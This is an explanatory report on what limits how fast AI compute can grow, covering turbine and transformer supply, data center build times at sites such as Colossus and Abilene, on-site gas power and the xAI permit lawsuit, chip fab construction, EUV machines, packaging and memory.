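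But expanding is risky for turbine makers. Suppose a company with a 120 GW backlog doubles its output from 20 GW a year to 40, and new orders then drop to 20 GW a year. It would work through the backlog in six years and then have twice the capacity it needed. If it stays at 20 GW, it keeps a full order book and can charge high prices. That choice mostly hurts the customers who have to wait. An AI company could reduce the risk by paying for a production line itself or by guaranteeing to buy turbines well into the 2030s, but it would still have to wait for the new line to start working.

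Competition could also shorten the wait for gas turbines. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of gas turbine orders from the US, according to ServerNews. Long waits at established makers give customers a reason to try suppliers they would once have considered too risky.

A turbine company also can't double its output unless its suppliers expand. The blades in the hottest part of a large turbine work in gas hotter than their melting point, so specialist foundries grow many of them as single metal crystals with cooling channels inside. Aircraft engine makers compete for the same foundries.

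Transformer makers are building new factories, but building one takes about as long as the current wait for a transformer. In September 2025 Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million plant for large power transformers in Virginia, with production planned for 2028. Siemens Energy announced a plant in North Carolina in 2024, with production planned for 2027. Trench expects its new factory, also in North Carolina, to start making parts for the highest-voltage US lines in late 2027. Other companies have bought existing capacity. GE Vernova agreed in October 2025 to pay $5.28 billion for the half of the transformer maker Prolec GE that it didn't own, according to OE Digital's *GE Vernova Profit Tops Q3 Expectations on Equipment Orders*. The buyer in such a deal can choose whose orders to fill first, but the deal itself doesn't increase the supply of transformers.

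Policy slows down even equipment that is easy to get, such as wind turbines, which are among the fastest power sources to build. In December 2025 Strazik said that US wind farm owners had done enough early work to protect at least 10 GW of upgrades to old turbines, but were holding back orders because they didn't know what tariffs they would face. GE Vernova's forecast assumed that the US would build about 4 GW of onshore wind a year by 2028, down from the mid to high teens five years earlier.

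### How fast China builds

China provides the best evidence of how much faster construction could go. It had about 3,890 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2025, around 540 GW more than a year earlier, according to its National Energy Administration. The US added about 53 GW of large power plants that year, according to the US Energy Information Administration. China's total includes rooftop solar and the US figure doesn't, which exaggerates the gap somewhat, but China still built several times as much.

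Most of the new capacity was solar (about 315 GW) and wind (about 120 GW). In China, a solar farm's average output is about an eighth of its rated capacity and a wind farm's is about a quarter, so one year's solar and wind additions would supply about 70 GW on average. That is more than twice the 30 GW of AI data centers in Epoch AI's comparison of national grids, though China's other electricity users need most of it. China also opened almost 80 GW of coal plants in 2025. Chinese companies make the steam turbines that coal plants use, so these plants avoid the queue for large gas turbines.

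China's grid companies can also connect an enormous amount of equipment quickly when the projects are ready and the deadline is firm. In May 2025 developers connected about 93 GW of solar, because less generous pricing rules took effect on June 1. In June they connected about 14 GW. Many of the May projects had been under construction for months, so the rush doesn't show that a solar farm can be built in a few weeks.

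China builds far more solar farms at once than the US does, but it doesn't build each one many times faster. Chinese builders usually finish a nuclear reactor in five to seven years, while the first new unit at Vogtle in the US took ten. The Chinese builders repeat similar designs and move experienced crews from one site to the next, whereas the US had almost stopped building reactors before Vogtle.

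China also builds quickly because it accepts the overcapacity that Western turbine makers fear. By 2024 the world's solar panel factories, most of them Chinese, could make well over 1,000 GW of panels a year, nearly twice what the world installed. Prices collapsed and the largest manufacturers lost billions of dollars, but anyone who wanted panels could get them almost at once. China's state-owned power companies and banks can also pay for plants and power lines before customers have signed contracts.

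Other countries would need years to match this even if they changed their rules today, because they would first have to build the factories and train the workers. China spent more than two decades doing both, and it makes its own transformers and electrical steel in large quantities. Its example suggests that a five-year wait for power comes mostly from limited factory capacity and slow approvals, since the physical work on most kinds of power plant takes one to three years.

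## How fast can a data center be built, with or without the grid?

Building a data center's shell takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. The average wait for grid power is about four years, so a developer that relies on the utility can have a finished building sit empty for years. The fastest AI developers have avoided much of both waits by reusing old industrial buildings and generating their own electricity.

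### The steps of a build

A developer first secures land and applies for building, water and air permits. Even a grid-powered site normally needs an air permit, because its backup generators burn diesel. Crews clear the land, pour foundations and put up the frame and roof. They then install the electrical equipment indoors and the cooling units, generators and substation outdoors. Technicians then bring in the racks, connect them to the cooling pipes and the network, and test everything under load.

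Many of these steps overlap. One crew can build the substation while another finishes the roof, and a site with several buildings can open the first while the last is still a frame. But the racks can't run until they have a roof, power and cooling, so some work always comes at the end. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, or longer if the power or cooling equipment hasn't arrived. On that assumption, a developer that buys an empty warehouse still has about five months of work to do.

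Bigger data centers don't necessarily take longer to build. SynMax, a company that monitors construction by satellite, tracked 138 US data center projects due to open in 2025. It found that build times depended mainly on the construction method, not on which company was building.

### How outsiders measure a site

The best public record of build times is Epoch AI's database, which covered 99 AI data centers in late November 2026. Its researchers find sites through news reports, permits and company statements. They then check satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, a combination that ordinary warehouses lack.

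Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use. Epoch AI counts and measures the fans, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the calculation is then

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

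where the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google data center in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure.

The true cooling capacity could be half or twice an estimate based only on product specifications. Where Epoch AI had other evidence of a site's power, its estimates were 77 to 118 percent of the power that evidence indicated. This test is somewhat generous because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same cases. It also checks the model against permits, which often list every generator and sometimes include blueprints. For the Abilene site, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

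Satellite images don't show whether the chips inside a building are running. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four of Abilene's eight buildings were operating. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips, said 200 MW was operational, the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch AI now estimates that the other two of those four opened in late May.

A rival could also hide some of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. The database can easily miss sites below 100 MW, so a developer could try to conceal a gigawatt by splitting it among more than ten such sites. Cooling and power equipment can also be hard to see, since some of Amazon's buildings have no visible cooling fans and Chinese substations are often indoors. Even when a site is visible, outsiders may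 not know which AI company is renting it.

### Build times for gigawatt sites

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total facility power at 1 to 3.6 years, a range that includes projections for unfinished sites. Epoch AI also forecast when five US sites would reach 1 GW, and those dates can be compared with the sites' actual progress.

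| Site | Forecast for 1 GW, made in November 2025 | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | Above 1 GW |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | Passed 1 GW between April and June |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 0.76 to 0.89 GW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 0.81 to 0.95 GW |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | Passed 1 GW around November |

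At least four of the five sites missed the forecast. The outcomes are Epoch AI's latest estimates of IT power, multiplied by 1.2 to 1.4 to give total facility power. Some of the shortfall may come from Epoch AI revising its estimates of what each building holds, since Fairwater Atlanta was a borderline case from the start. The completion date for Microsoft's larger Fairwater site in Wisconsin has also slipped, from September 2027 in Epoch AI's November 2025 projection to the second quarter of 2028 in its current one.

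Delays of a few months haven't stopped the largest sites from growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, since August 2024 the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more computation per watt.

### Colossus in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, built the best-known example of a fast data center. It started with a closed Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first visible work to April 24, 2024. The site had 35 MW of IT power on August 11 and 139 MW on September 2, enough for 100,000 H100 chips. That took 131 days, close to the 122 days reported in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Capacity reached 278 MW in February 2025 and 340 MW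 in July.

The 122 days don't include constructing the building, because the factory already existed, or manufacturing the 100,000 chips, which xAI must have secured early. For power, xAI brought in mobile gas generators from VoltaGrid in June 2024. Grid power came later. By May 2025 the local utility was supplying 150 MW and xAI had requested another 150 MW, according to *Colossus 1 & 2* by Cleanview, which tracks power and data center projects. As the grid supply grew, xAI removed temporary turbines. Aerial photographs had shown 35 at the peak, and 12 remained in May 2026.

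The first phase made Colossus the largest AI data center in the world, but the lead lasted less than ten months. Amazon's New Carlisle site overtook it in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. Amazon had started building New Carlisle long before anyone knew how quickly xAI would finish.

For Colossus 2, xAI bought a warehouse of about a million square feet, built in 2023, and the site of an old Duke Energy power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives these dates:

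| Date | Stage | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Land clearing begins beside the warehouse | 0 |
| October 19, 2025 | First cluster running | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | Second cluster running | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | Next expansion running | 946 MW |

By late November the site had reached 1,246 MW, which put it ahead of New Carlisle, the leader in Epoch AI's earlier ranking.

xAI went from clearing land to 946 MW in under 16 months, and as of May 2026 the site had no grid power. Cooling for 200 MW was in place after about six months, but the gas turbines weren't fully connected then, and the first cluster started more than a month later. Getting from there to nearly a gigawatt took eight months. Both steps were slower than Bisnow had reported. It said xAI took six months to reach 200 MW and could reach a gigawatt three months later.

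### Abilene, Texas

The developer Crusoe built the Abilene site on open land, so it is a better guide to how long a new data center takes to build. Crusoe began clearing land for the first two buildings around May 31, 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, while crews were still finishing Building 1.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power |
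|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW |

The May and November dates are estimates, but Oracle reported the 618 MW figure in September. The first building took about 16 months from land clearing to operation, as did Buildings 3 and 4. Because Crusoe worked on several buildings at once, the site then added 721 MW in 13 months. A rival that starts a similar site from nothing would get no compute for more than a year, then a lot of it quickly.

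Abilene also had a head start on power. Its 200 MW substation dated from 2022 and was expanded in 2024, and Epoch AI judges that it was enough for the first two buildings. Crusoe ordered ten gas turbines in December 2024 and completed them in January 2026, after both buildings were running, so the existing grid connection probably did more than the turbines to get the site started. The turbines then added 360 MW while crews finished a new 1 GW substation.

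Bringing all eight buildings into operation took 29 months, compared with less than 16 months for a similar amount of power at Colossus 2. xAI's use of an existing warehouse and its willingness to run entirely on gas turbines explain part of the difference. Few other developers could copy this approach exactly, because the supply of huge empty buildings near old power plants is limited.

### Generating power on site

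On-site power has gone from an improvisation to a common plan in about two years. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a Cleanview analysis, identified 59 US data centers with plans to generate a combined total of about 90 GW on site, more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity. Worldwide, the research firm BloombergNEF counted about 114 GW of planned on-site gas power, with almost 90 percent of the projects in the US, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

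Only about 2 GW of this capacity was operating in the US by mid-2026, three quarters of it at the two Colossus sites. About 60 percent of the planned capacity had no permit yet. Thomas expects around 3 GW to be operating by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027. For comparison, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database can use about 20 GW in total. Not all of the planned capacity would power computers, because a site that generates its own power needs spare generators.

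Only one of the projects Thomas reviewed plans to use the large turbines that have waits of several years. The others use smaller equipment:

| Equipment | Size of one unit | How soon it can arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine on a trailer | About 35 MW | 14 days to install, according to GE Vernova, once a unit is available |
| Turbine based on an aircraft engine | 35 to 50 MW | 13 months from order to completion at Abilene |
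| Gas piston engine | 0.5 to 4.5 MW | 8 to 19 months for a 2 GW Caterpillar order |
| Fuel cell, which makes electricity from gas without burning it | Many small modules | Depends on Bloom Energy, which made about 1 GW a year in mid-2026 |

This equipment is running short too. Crusoe told the aircraft company Boom Supersonic that it had "bought all the turbines we can get". It then ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom, which had never sold a power generation product. First deliveries are due in 2027. Other developers are buying refurbished Boeing 747 engines to generate power. Bloom plans to double its fuel cell output to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, but a single OpenAI and Oracle site in New Mexico needs up to 2.45 GW of Bloom's cells.

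Small machines usually burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a large modern plant, but AI developers can afford it. Thomas estimates that a gigawatt of AI data center earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year. If on-site power cost $50 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, a site using 1 GW around the clock would pay an extra $438 million a year. Opening one year earlier would bring in enough revenue to cover that premium for more than 20 years. Most of the revenue goes toward the chips, but the gap is wide enough that higher fuel costs rarely determine whether a developer generates power on site.

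Reliability is a bigger problem, because a grid can draw on hundreds of power plants when one fails, while an isolated data center has only its own. Developers therefore use many small generating units. If a 400 MW site runs on twenty 20 MW turbines, one spare covers any single failure at about 5 percent extra cost. A site with one 400 MW turbine would need a second one for the same protection. Interruptions are also less of a problem for training than for serving customers, because a training run can save its progress and resume.

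Batteries respond within milliseconds, which lets them handle a training run's power draw when it jumps or drops faster than any engine can follow. They don't generate electricity, so a site still needs turbines, engines or fuel cells. Many developers plan to connect to the grid eventually and keep their generators as backup.

### The dispute over the Memphis turbines

xAI avoided the wait for an air permit at Southaven by putting its turbines on trailers. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that they were exempt, because they were mobile and each would stay for less than 12 months. By the following April xAI had installed at least 27 turbines, able to generate at least 495 MW, according to the complaint that the civil rights group NAACP filed that month. The group says these could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. It wants the court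 to order pollution controls and impose fines.

xAI kept adding turbines after the lawsuit began. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May 2026, with a capacity of about 1.3 GW. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The state had approved 41 permanent generators in March, but xAI hadn't installed any of those by May, and opponents had appealed the permit.

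In June the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. The Defense Department argued that the data center was critical to national security (DiGangi 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). On October 19 the court rejected the government's attempt to end the case. On October 30 Judge Debra M. Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss it, ruling that the turbines don't count as "mobile sources" and so aren't exempt (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

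The ruling came 15 months after the regulator's advice, and by then Colossus 2 was among the largest AI data centers in the world. Fines alone might not have deterred xAI. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, so xAI would owe about $100 million a month if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation a day. By comparison, Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at the two Colossus sites. An order to switch off the turbines would be far more serious. Other developers now have reason to doubt that putting turbines on trailers will exempt them from needing a permit.

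### What slows building in late 2026

Permits and fuel supply are delaying several sites that were supposed to bypass the grid. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply OpenAI and Oracle's site there, and Thomas expects the site to miss its 2027 opening date. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant. Nebius promised Microsoft computing capacity there in nine stages, seven of which depend on the plant running in 2026. Ohio, by contrast, has a 45-day approval process for on-site power that requires no public hearing.

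Local opposition can change a project or block later ones. In New Mexico, it helped persuade the developers to replace gas turbines with fuel cells, which emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide. Lordstown, Ohio, which already hosts one OpenAI project, has banned future data centers. Residents of Southaven have filed a separate class action over noise, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). On October 6, 2026, the Memphis city council voted 7 to 5 to postpone a decision on a 12-month halt to new data centers, according to Baxtel's *xAI*. Halts on new approvals can favor companies that built early, since their sites keep running while newcomers have to look elsewhere.

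Skilled workers are another limit, especially electricians, who usually train for four or five years in the US. A developer can hire more of them by paying higher wages, but in the short run many will come from other construction projects. Building in stages helps because crews can move from one building to the next, as long as the next one is ready for them. A company with a long series of planned sites can offer years of steady work, which makes recruiting easier than it is for a newcomer that needs a few thousand people for a single two-year project.

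## How long does it take to build a chip fab and raise chip output?

A developer with power and a finished building still needs chips. A new fab for advanced chips takes three to five years to reach full output, about as long as the wait for a large gas turbine. But chipmakers can get more AI chips out of the fabs they already run, sometimes within months.

### From an empty site to full output

Finding a site for a fab is harder than finding one for a data center. According to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for the Georgetown research center CSET, a fab can need hundreds of acres with little seismic activity and few vibrations from roads or railways, about five million gallons of water a day, and skilled workers nearby. It also needs very reliable power. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, Samsung's fab there shut down for several weeks, costing the company more than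 $270 million.

Permits for a large US fab can take 12 to 18 months, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Builders then put up the shell, which accounts for 20 to 40 percent of the total cost. The shell houses the cleanroom, where filters remove almost all dust from the air because a single particle can ruin a chip. Most of the remaining money goes on machines. The largest arrive in pieces, and one advanced lithography machine fills 40 freight containers.

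Once the machines work individually, engineers get them working together by running test wafers and adjusting hundreds of steps until the chips meet their specifications. This stage is called process qualification. TSMC plans to start volume production at its second Arizona fab in the third quarter of 2027, more than 14 months after construction finished. Chief executive C.C. Wei said in April 2026 that construction was complete, according to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and the company was still installing machines in October.

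Output then grows as the fab runs more wafers and as yield, the share of working chips, improves. A simple model of yield is

yield ≈ e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimeters and D is the average number of defects per square centimeter. A large AI die covers about 8 square centimeters. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 45 percent of such dies have no defect. Halving the number of defects raises that to 67 percent, so the same wafers provide about one and a half times as many good dies. A phone chip of 1 square centimeter would improve only from 90 to 95 percent. AI chips therefore gain more from a maturing process, and suffer more from a new one. The model understates the usable share, because designers can switch off a faulty part of a large die and sell the rest.

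Wei says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Both figures apply to a company that already knows how to make the chips. Developing a new manufacturing process, building the capacity and reaching high volume take five to seven years in total, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

Even in a working fab, a wafer takes months to finish. Machines add a layer of material, print a pattern on it and etch it, then repeat the cycle dozens of times. By a common rule of thumb, each patterned layer takes one to one and a half days, so an advanced chip with about 80 layers would spend 80 to 120 days in the fab. TSMC held 82 days' worth of inventory at the end of September 2026, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the company's October call. Much of that inventory was presumably unfinished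 wafers, which is consistent with the estimate.

Chips from a wafer started today would be doing AI work in roughly 6 to 12 months, including the time Epoch AI estimates for packaging, sale and installation.

### Construction times by country

VerWey compared 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to first production, with large differences between regions.

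| Place | Average days, 1990–2020 | Average days, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | — |
| South Korea | 620 | — |
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 |
| China | 701 | 675 |
| United States | 736 (all of the Americas) | 918 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | — |

The US has become slower at building fabs. In the 1990s, companies built 55 fabs in the US, taking an average of 665 days each. In the 2010s, they built 22 there, while China built 95.

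US fabs took nine months longer to build than Taiwanese ones in the 2010s, and VerWey blames US permit rules for part of that gap. But his figures leave out permitting before construction, so those early permits can't explain it. Lack of practice is probably a large part of the reason. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* notes that the US had seen no large-scale fab construction for more than 20 years, so few builders had the experience, and chipmakers had to compete with other industries for those who did. Data centers have since added to that competition.

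These averages are shorter than Wei's two to three years, partly because they include many small fabs that make simple chips. They also exclude expansions of existing fabs, which TSMC and Samsung often prefer to building on a new site.

An experienced company repeating a familiar design can still build a fab quickly. In October 2026 TSMC announced an additional fab in Tainan, Taiwan, for its 3-nanometer process, the second most advanced it has in production. It plans to reach volume production there in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement, though some of the preparation may have started earlier. The company already runs a cluster of fabs in Tainan and has made 3-nanometer chips since 2022, so it has trained crews nearby and little new technology to develop.

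### Arizona and Kumamoto

TSMC's projects in Arizona and in Kumamoto, Japan, allow a closer comparison, because one company is building in both places.

| Fab | Process | Construction began | Volume production | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona 1 | 4 nm | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About 3.5 years |
| Kumamoto 1 | Older specialty processes | April 2022 | Late 2024 | About 2.7 years |
| Arizona 2 | 3 nm | Late 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (plan) | Almost 5 years |
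| Kumamoto 2 | 3 nm | By October 2025 | 2028 (plan) | 2 to 3 years |

TSMC's first Arizona fab opened about a year late, according to TrendForce. In 2023 TSMC blamed the delay on a shortage of workers who could install the specialized equipment, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. Japanese contractors worked around the clock on TSMC's first Kumamoto fab and finished the building in under two years. But that fab makes older kinds of chips, which are much easier to qualify, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of building in Japan.

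The second fabs are a fairer comparison, since both will make 3-nanometer chips. Construction in Kumamoto had begun by October 2025, according to TrendForce (2025), and on current plans it will take about half as long as in Arizona. But the Japanese date is still a target, and TSMC didn't always want to finish Arizona as fast as it could. Wei said in July 2026 that the schedule for new Arizona fabs depends mostly on the market and customers' needs. Now that demand has jumped, TSMC has moved the second Arizona fab's production date slightly earlier.

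A shortage of money or customers can delay a fab more than slow construction does. Intel planned to open a fab in Ohio in 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026 and later to around 2030, while it was short of both.

TSMC is now building on a much larger scale in Arizona. By January 2026 it had started a third fab there and was applying for permits for a fourth and for a packaging plant, according to Focus Taiwan. In July it raised its planned investment in the state by $100 billion, to $265 billion, but Wei gave no dates for the new fabs. TSMC expects to build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six abroad.

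Like the makers of gas turbines, TSMC worries about building too much. Wei said that each customer forecasts honestly, but that the forecasts add up to more than the real demand. TSMC has therefore begun sending staff to check the construction and power supply of US data centers, so that its chips don't end up in storage. It has still expanded much more aggressively than the turbine makers. It plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 alone, compared with a total of $101 billion over the previous three years.

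### Lithography machines

The most advanced chips depend on a machine that only one company makes. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on a wafer with light of a very short wavelength, and the Dutch company ASML is the sole supplier. (Export controls prevent it from selling these machines to China.)

ASML (2026) put its capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to increase this by 30 percent for 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, to about 110. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that by October the company was saying even this would not fully meet demand. *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that ASML is now looking for ways to expand further.

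ASML's customers are already eager to secure orders for 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026). A newcomer that orders today therefore can't count on getting many of ASML's machines before 2029. Building a fab takes about as long, so the wait may not delay a company that orders the machines before it starts building.

Toolmakers' established customers are in a better position. TSMC said in July 2026 that it expected no bottlenecks in its expansion, because it works with toolmakers well in advance.

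ASML can carry out its planned expansion without building new cleanrooms, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Expanding further would depend on its suppliers, such as the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors that focus the light. The mirrors' surfaces have to be smooth to within a fraction of a nanometer.

Printing capacity can rise faster than growth of 30 percent a year suggests. EUV machines last for many years, so each year's production adds to those already in use. Chipmakers can also buy upgrades that let an old machine process more wafers. ASML's sales of upgrades and service reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of its revenue.

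### Packaging and memory

The packaging shortage eased in 2025, but by mid-2026 it was holding back chip production again. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

Packaging is still the easiest of these limits to relax. Equipment for a packaging line costs less than equipment for a fab, and TSMC's spending on packaging, testing, masks and related items is only 10 to 20 percent of its budget, or about $6 billion to $13 billion in 2026.

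Bigger packages use up some of the new capacity. Engineers measure packages in reticles, and one reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, about 8.6 square centimeters. TSMC now makes five-reticle packages and is developing a 14-reticle one. A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 707 square centimeters, enough for at most 16 five-reticle packages or five 14-reticle ones, and fewer in practice because rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle. The number of accelerators therefore grows more slowly than the monthly wafer figures, although each larger accelerator does more work.

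TSMC plans to respond by packaging chips on rectangular panels, which waste less space. In July Wei expected the technology to be about a year away from being ready for production. Meanwhile, TSMC is sending some work to outside packaging firms, according to Focus Taiwan. Wei also said he would welcome customers using Intel's rival packaging method, because the chips Intel packages still need wafers, usually from TSMC.

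High-bandwidth memory is harder to expand because it needs its own fabs. It also uses about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same amount of data, so converting a production line to it reduces the supply of memory for phones and PCs. Memory makers are adding capacity for both kinds, according to Statementdog, and their newer designs need more steps on EUV machines. As a result, memory makers compete with TSMC for the machines ASML produces. They also need some of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers for the chip at the bottom of each memory stack.

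The US memory maker Micron broke ground on a fab in Idaho in September 2022. As of December 2025, it expected the first wafers in mid-2027, nearly five years after breaking ground, though a slump in memory prices in 2023 gave it little reason to hurry. Most fabs started during the current shortage will open in 2027 or later.

| Limit | Supply in 2026 | Expansion | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
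| EUV machines | About 65 | About 85 in 2027 and perhaps 110 in 2028 | Probably 2029 or later for many machines ordered now |
| Advanced packaging at TSMC | 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by year-end, according to Epoch AI | New plants in Taiwan and Arizona, then panels | Fivefold growth took about two years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Short until at least the end of 2027 | New and converted lines at all three makers | Several years for a new fab, less for a converted line |

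### More AI chips from existing fabs

A chipmaker can make large gains without a new fab. TSMC's revenue from its 3-nanometer process rose by about 70 percent between the first and third quarters of 2026, before any of its new 3-nanometer fabs had opened. The process's share of wafer revenue grew from 25 to 33 percent over that period, while the company's total revenue grew by 30 percent. Higher prices may explain some of the increase in 3-nanometer revenue, but probably not most of it. The first of the new fabs is due in the first half of 2027.

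TSMC got the extra output partly by converting machines from its 5-nanometer lines to 3-nanometer work, which is possible because the two processes share much of their equipment. It also shares capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines when one runs short, and is closing two old fabs to use their space for more advanced chips. Better yields and faster machines increase output from the same floor area.

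A chipmaker can also make more AI chips by using wafers that now go to phones and PCs. At TSMC, however, AI has so far taken most of the new capacity and left phone makers with roughly what they had. Smartphone revenue rose slightly between the first and third quarters of 2026, from about $9.3 billion to $9.8 billion. Its share of TSMC's revenue fell from 26 to 21 percent because total revenue grew faster, while the share from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 61 to 68 percent.

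Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used 11 percent of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, and TSMC's forecasts allow a rough update. In January 2026 the company expected its AI accelerator revenue to grow by 55 to 60 percent a year, while its 5- and 3-nanometer capacity was growing by about 25 percent a year. If AI's wafer use grows as fast as that revenue, its share would reach about 17 percent after two years. The true figure could be higher, since Wei said in July that AI demand had become stronger than TSMC forecast in January.

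| AI share of leading-edge wafers today | Growth if AI took half of the rest | Growth if AI took all of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 11 percent | 5.0 times | 9.1 times |
| 17 percent | 3.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 30 percent | 2.2 times | 3.3 times |

In the middle case, AI companies could more than triple their supply of wafers without any new fabs by taking half of what everyone else uses. If their demand doubled every year, this supply would meet it for a little under two years. After that, the number of AI chips could grow only as fast as fab capacity did, although each new generation of chips would still do more computation per wafer.

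Even taking half may be too optimistic, because some of the other wafers already become processors and network chips for AI data centers, and AI agents are increasing demand for ordinary processors. Extra AI dies would also be useless without more memory and packaging.

Outbidding the phone makers may not be easy either. TSMC says it doesn't favor any customer when capacity is tight, and Wei has ruled out suddenly raising prices four- or fivefold, because customers couldn't survive it. But phone makers may give up wafers anyway, because AI has made memory so expensive that cheaper phones and PCs are selling less well, so their makers need fewer other chips.

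These routes are much faster than building a fab, but they mostly help companies that already have a chip in production. Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* reports that customers now start working with TSMC up to three years ahead. A developer that decides today to design its first chip may find that others have already claimed the spare wafers.

### AI companies' own fabs

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI design AI chips but pay other companies, mainly TSMC, to make them. The only large attempt by an AI developer's owner to build its own fabs is Terafab, a joint venture between Tesla and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

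The main site of SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab project is in Grimes County, Texas. The plan is for more than 100 million square feet and at least 3,000 jobs, with an initial investment of $16.8 billion, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). Work on a second site, at Tesla's factory in Austin, began in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas*. Jin (2026) reports in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* that by late September crews at the Texas production complex had poured concrete foundations and were still clearing land.

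On October 20, 2026, Elon Musk told investors that Terafab aims for volume production by the third quarter of 2028. He called the schedule "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). The eventual goal is to make enough chips each year to draw a terawatt (1,000 GW) of power, about 50 times the combined power of all 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database.

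The 2028 date leaves Terafab about two years to go from the first foundations to volume production. TSMC, with decades of experience, allows two to three years for construction alone. Terafab also has to obtain a manufacturing process, train a workforce and get EUV machines from a supplier that can't meet existing customers' demand. Terafab's initial budget is also small, since TSMC's first three Arizona fabs cost about $22 billion each. It can't use the shortcuts that made Colossus quick, because nobody has an empty advanced fab to sell or rents out EUV machines.

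Terafab's best chance of meeting its schedule may be to partner with a company that already makes advanced chips. In October TSMC confirmed that it was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. Wei said various arrangements were possible, but that TSMC would have to operate the fab. Such a deal could give Terafab a proven process and access to trained engineers, but it would also leave Musk's companies dependent on the supplier that their rivals use.

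## Which shortage holds back which rival?

A developer can run only as many chips as it can house and power. Suppose it can get chips for 10 GW of data centers, buildings for 9 GW and electricity for 6 GW. It can then run 6 GW of chips. Another gigawatt of electricity would raise that to 7 GW, while more chips or buildings would add nothing, so electricity is the binding constraint.

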